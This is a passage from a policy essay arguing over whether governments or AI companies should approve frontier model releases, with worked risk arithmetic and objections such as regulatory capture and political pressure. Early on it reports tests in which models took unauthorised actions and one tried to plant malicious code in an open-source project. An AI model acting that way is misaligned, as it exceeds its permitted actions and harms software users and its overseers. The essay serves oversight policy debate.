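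A legal right to test would protect testers' access if a company changed its mind or another government objected, as the White House did in September. But the law would have to specify what testers get. In late July, UK AISI ran 122 hacking tests with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. Models took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, and one model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The tests revealed a serious danger, but they did not show how well the filters work. A developer could therefore comply with a badly written testing law without anyone attacking its safeguards.

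Parliament would also have to decide whether the institute should judge the results or only report them. If the institute had the power to block launches, it could lose some of the companies' voluntary cooperation. A law could more easily make companies hand over documents than make their engineers helpful.

### Why give the decision to somebody else?

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory independent audits, because companies decide how much voluntary audits cover. One signatory, FAR.AI, has tested models for OpenAI and might gain work from such a rule, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

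The best argument is about who pays for a mistake. Suppose that launching now, instead of after a month of repairs, earns a company an extra $300 million and adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected damage is

0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

If the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

In this example, the company gains by launching even though the public loses more than three times what the company earns. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises with any harm larger than the company's assets. Larger fines and damages cannot fully correct it, because nobody can collect them from a bankrupt company. Someone who counts the whole loss has to be able to block the release beforehand. OpenAI's board committee has that power, but the committee is part of the organisation it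 supervises.

A public standard would also help when rivals are careless. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave themselves room to accept more risk if competitors do. If every developer had to meet the same minimum, a careful company would lose less by delaying a release. But a developer abroad, beyond the law's reach, could still release a poorly protected model.

### Objections to a public decision-maker

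There may not be enough people qualified to judge safeguards. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would need test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Governments, testing firms and developers are hiring from the same small group. Of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined the California agency that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. More money would help, but training people takes time. A regulator could start with the few most dangerous models, where a mistake would do the most harm.

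Delaying a release can harm the public as well as the company. OpenAI argues that defenders use its models to find and repair software flaws, so holding one back could leave hospitals and banks exposed for longer. With 67 days between releases, a two-month review of each model would take nearly all of that time. Resident examiners could shorten the delay by starting their review during development. A deadline would also help, but a law under which unfinished reviews count as approval would encourage companies to submit a huge file and wait.

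Examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its staff do, and may hope to work there. This is known as regulatory capture. Rotating examiners between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterward would reduce the danger. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent. Private auditors need this scrutiny at least as much as officials do. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose whom they hire, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

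Political pressure is the hardest objection to answer in the United States. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days, partly because it disliked Anthropic, and took two of the company's models off the market without publishing a standard. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, could block a critic's model or approve a friend's. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has had to sue for a copy of the White House's testing framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An agency would be harder to misuse if its head had a fixed term and it had to give written reasons for decisions that a court could review.

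Several governments may also reach different verdicts. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Suppose that three regulators each had to approve a model, that each passed 95% of good safeguards and 20% of bad ones, and that their mistakes were unrelated. Good safeguards would fail somewhere with probability

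1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%

while bad ones would pass everywhere only 0.2^3 = 0.8% of the time. A patchwork of approvals would therefore be both more annoying and much safer than a single one. In practice the regulators would probably read the same reports and share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. None of this applies to today's state laws, which require paperwork and not approval.

Nobody has yet settled what the decision-maker should require. The November proposal compares AI hazard levels to those for nuclear facilities, but officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, and jailbreaks have no equivalent measure. Six months is a short time to invent one, and a premature standard could force companies to focus on the wrong tests.

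That is a good reason to keep a standard provisional, but companies already make these decisions without a settled standard. A regulator could begin with requirements that few people would dispute, such as retesting every known universal jailbreak on the final configuration before launch. It could then require an independent team to spend a minimum number of hours on new attack attempts, and adjust that minimum as evidence came in.
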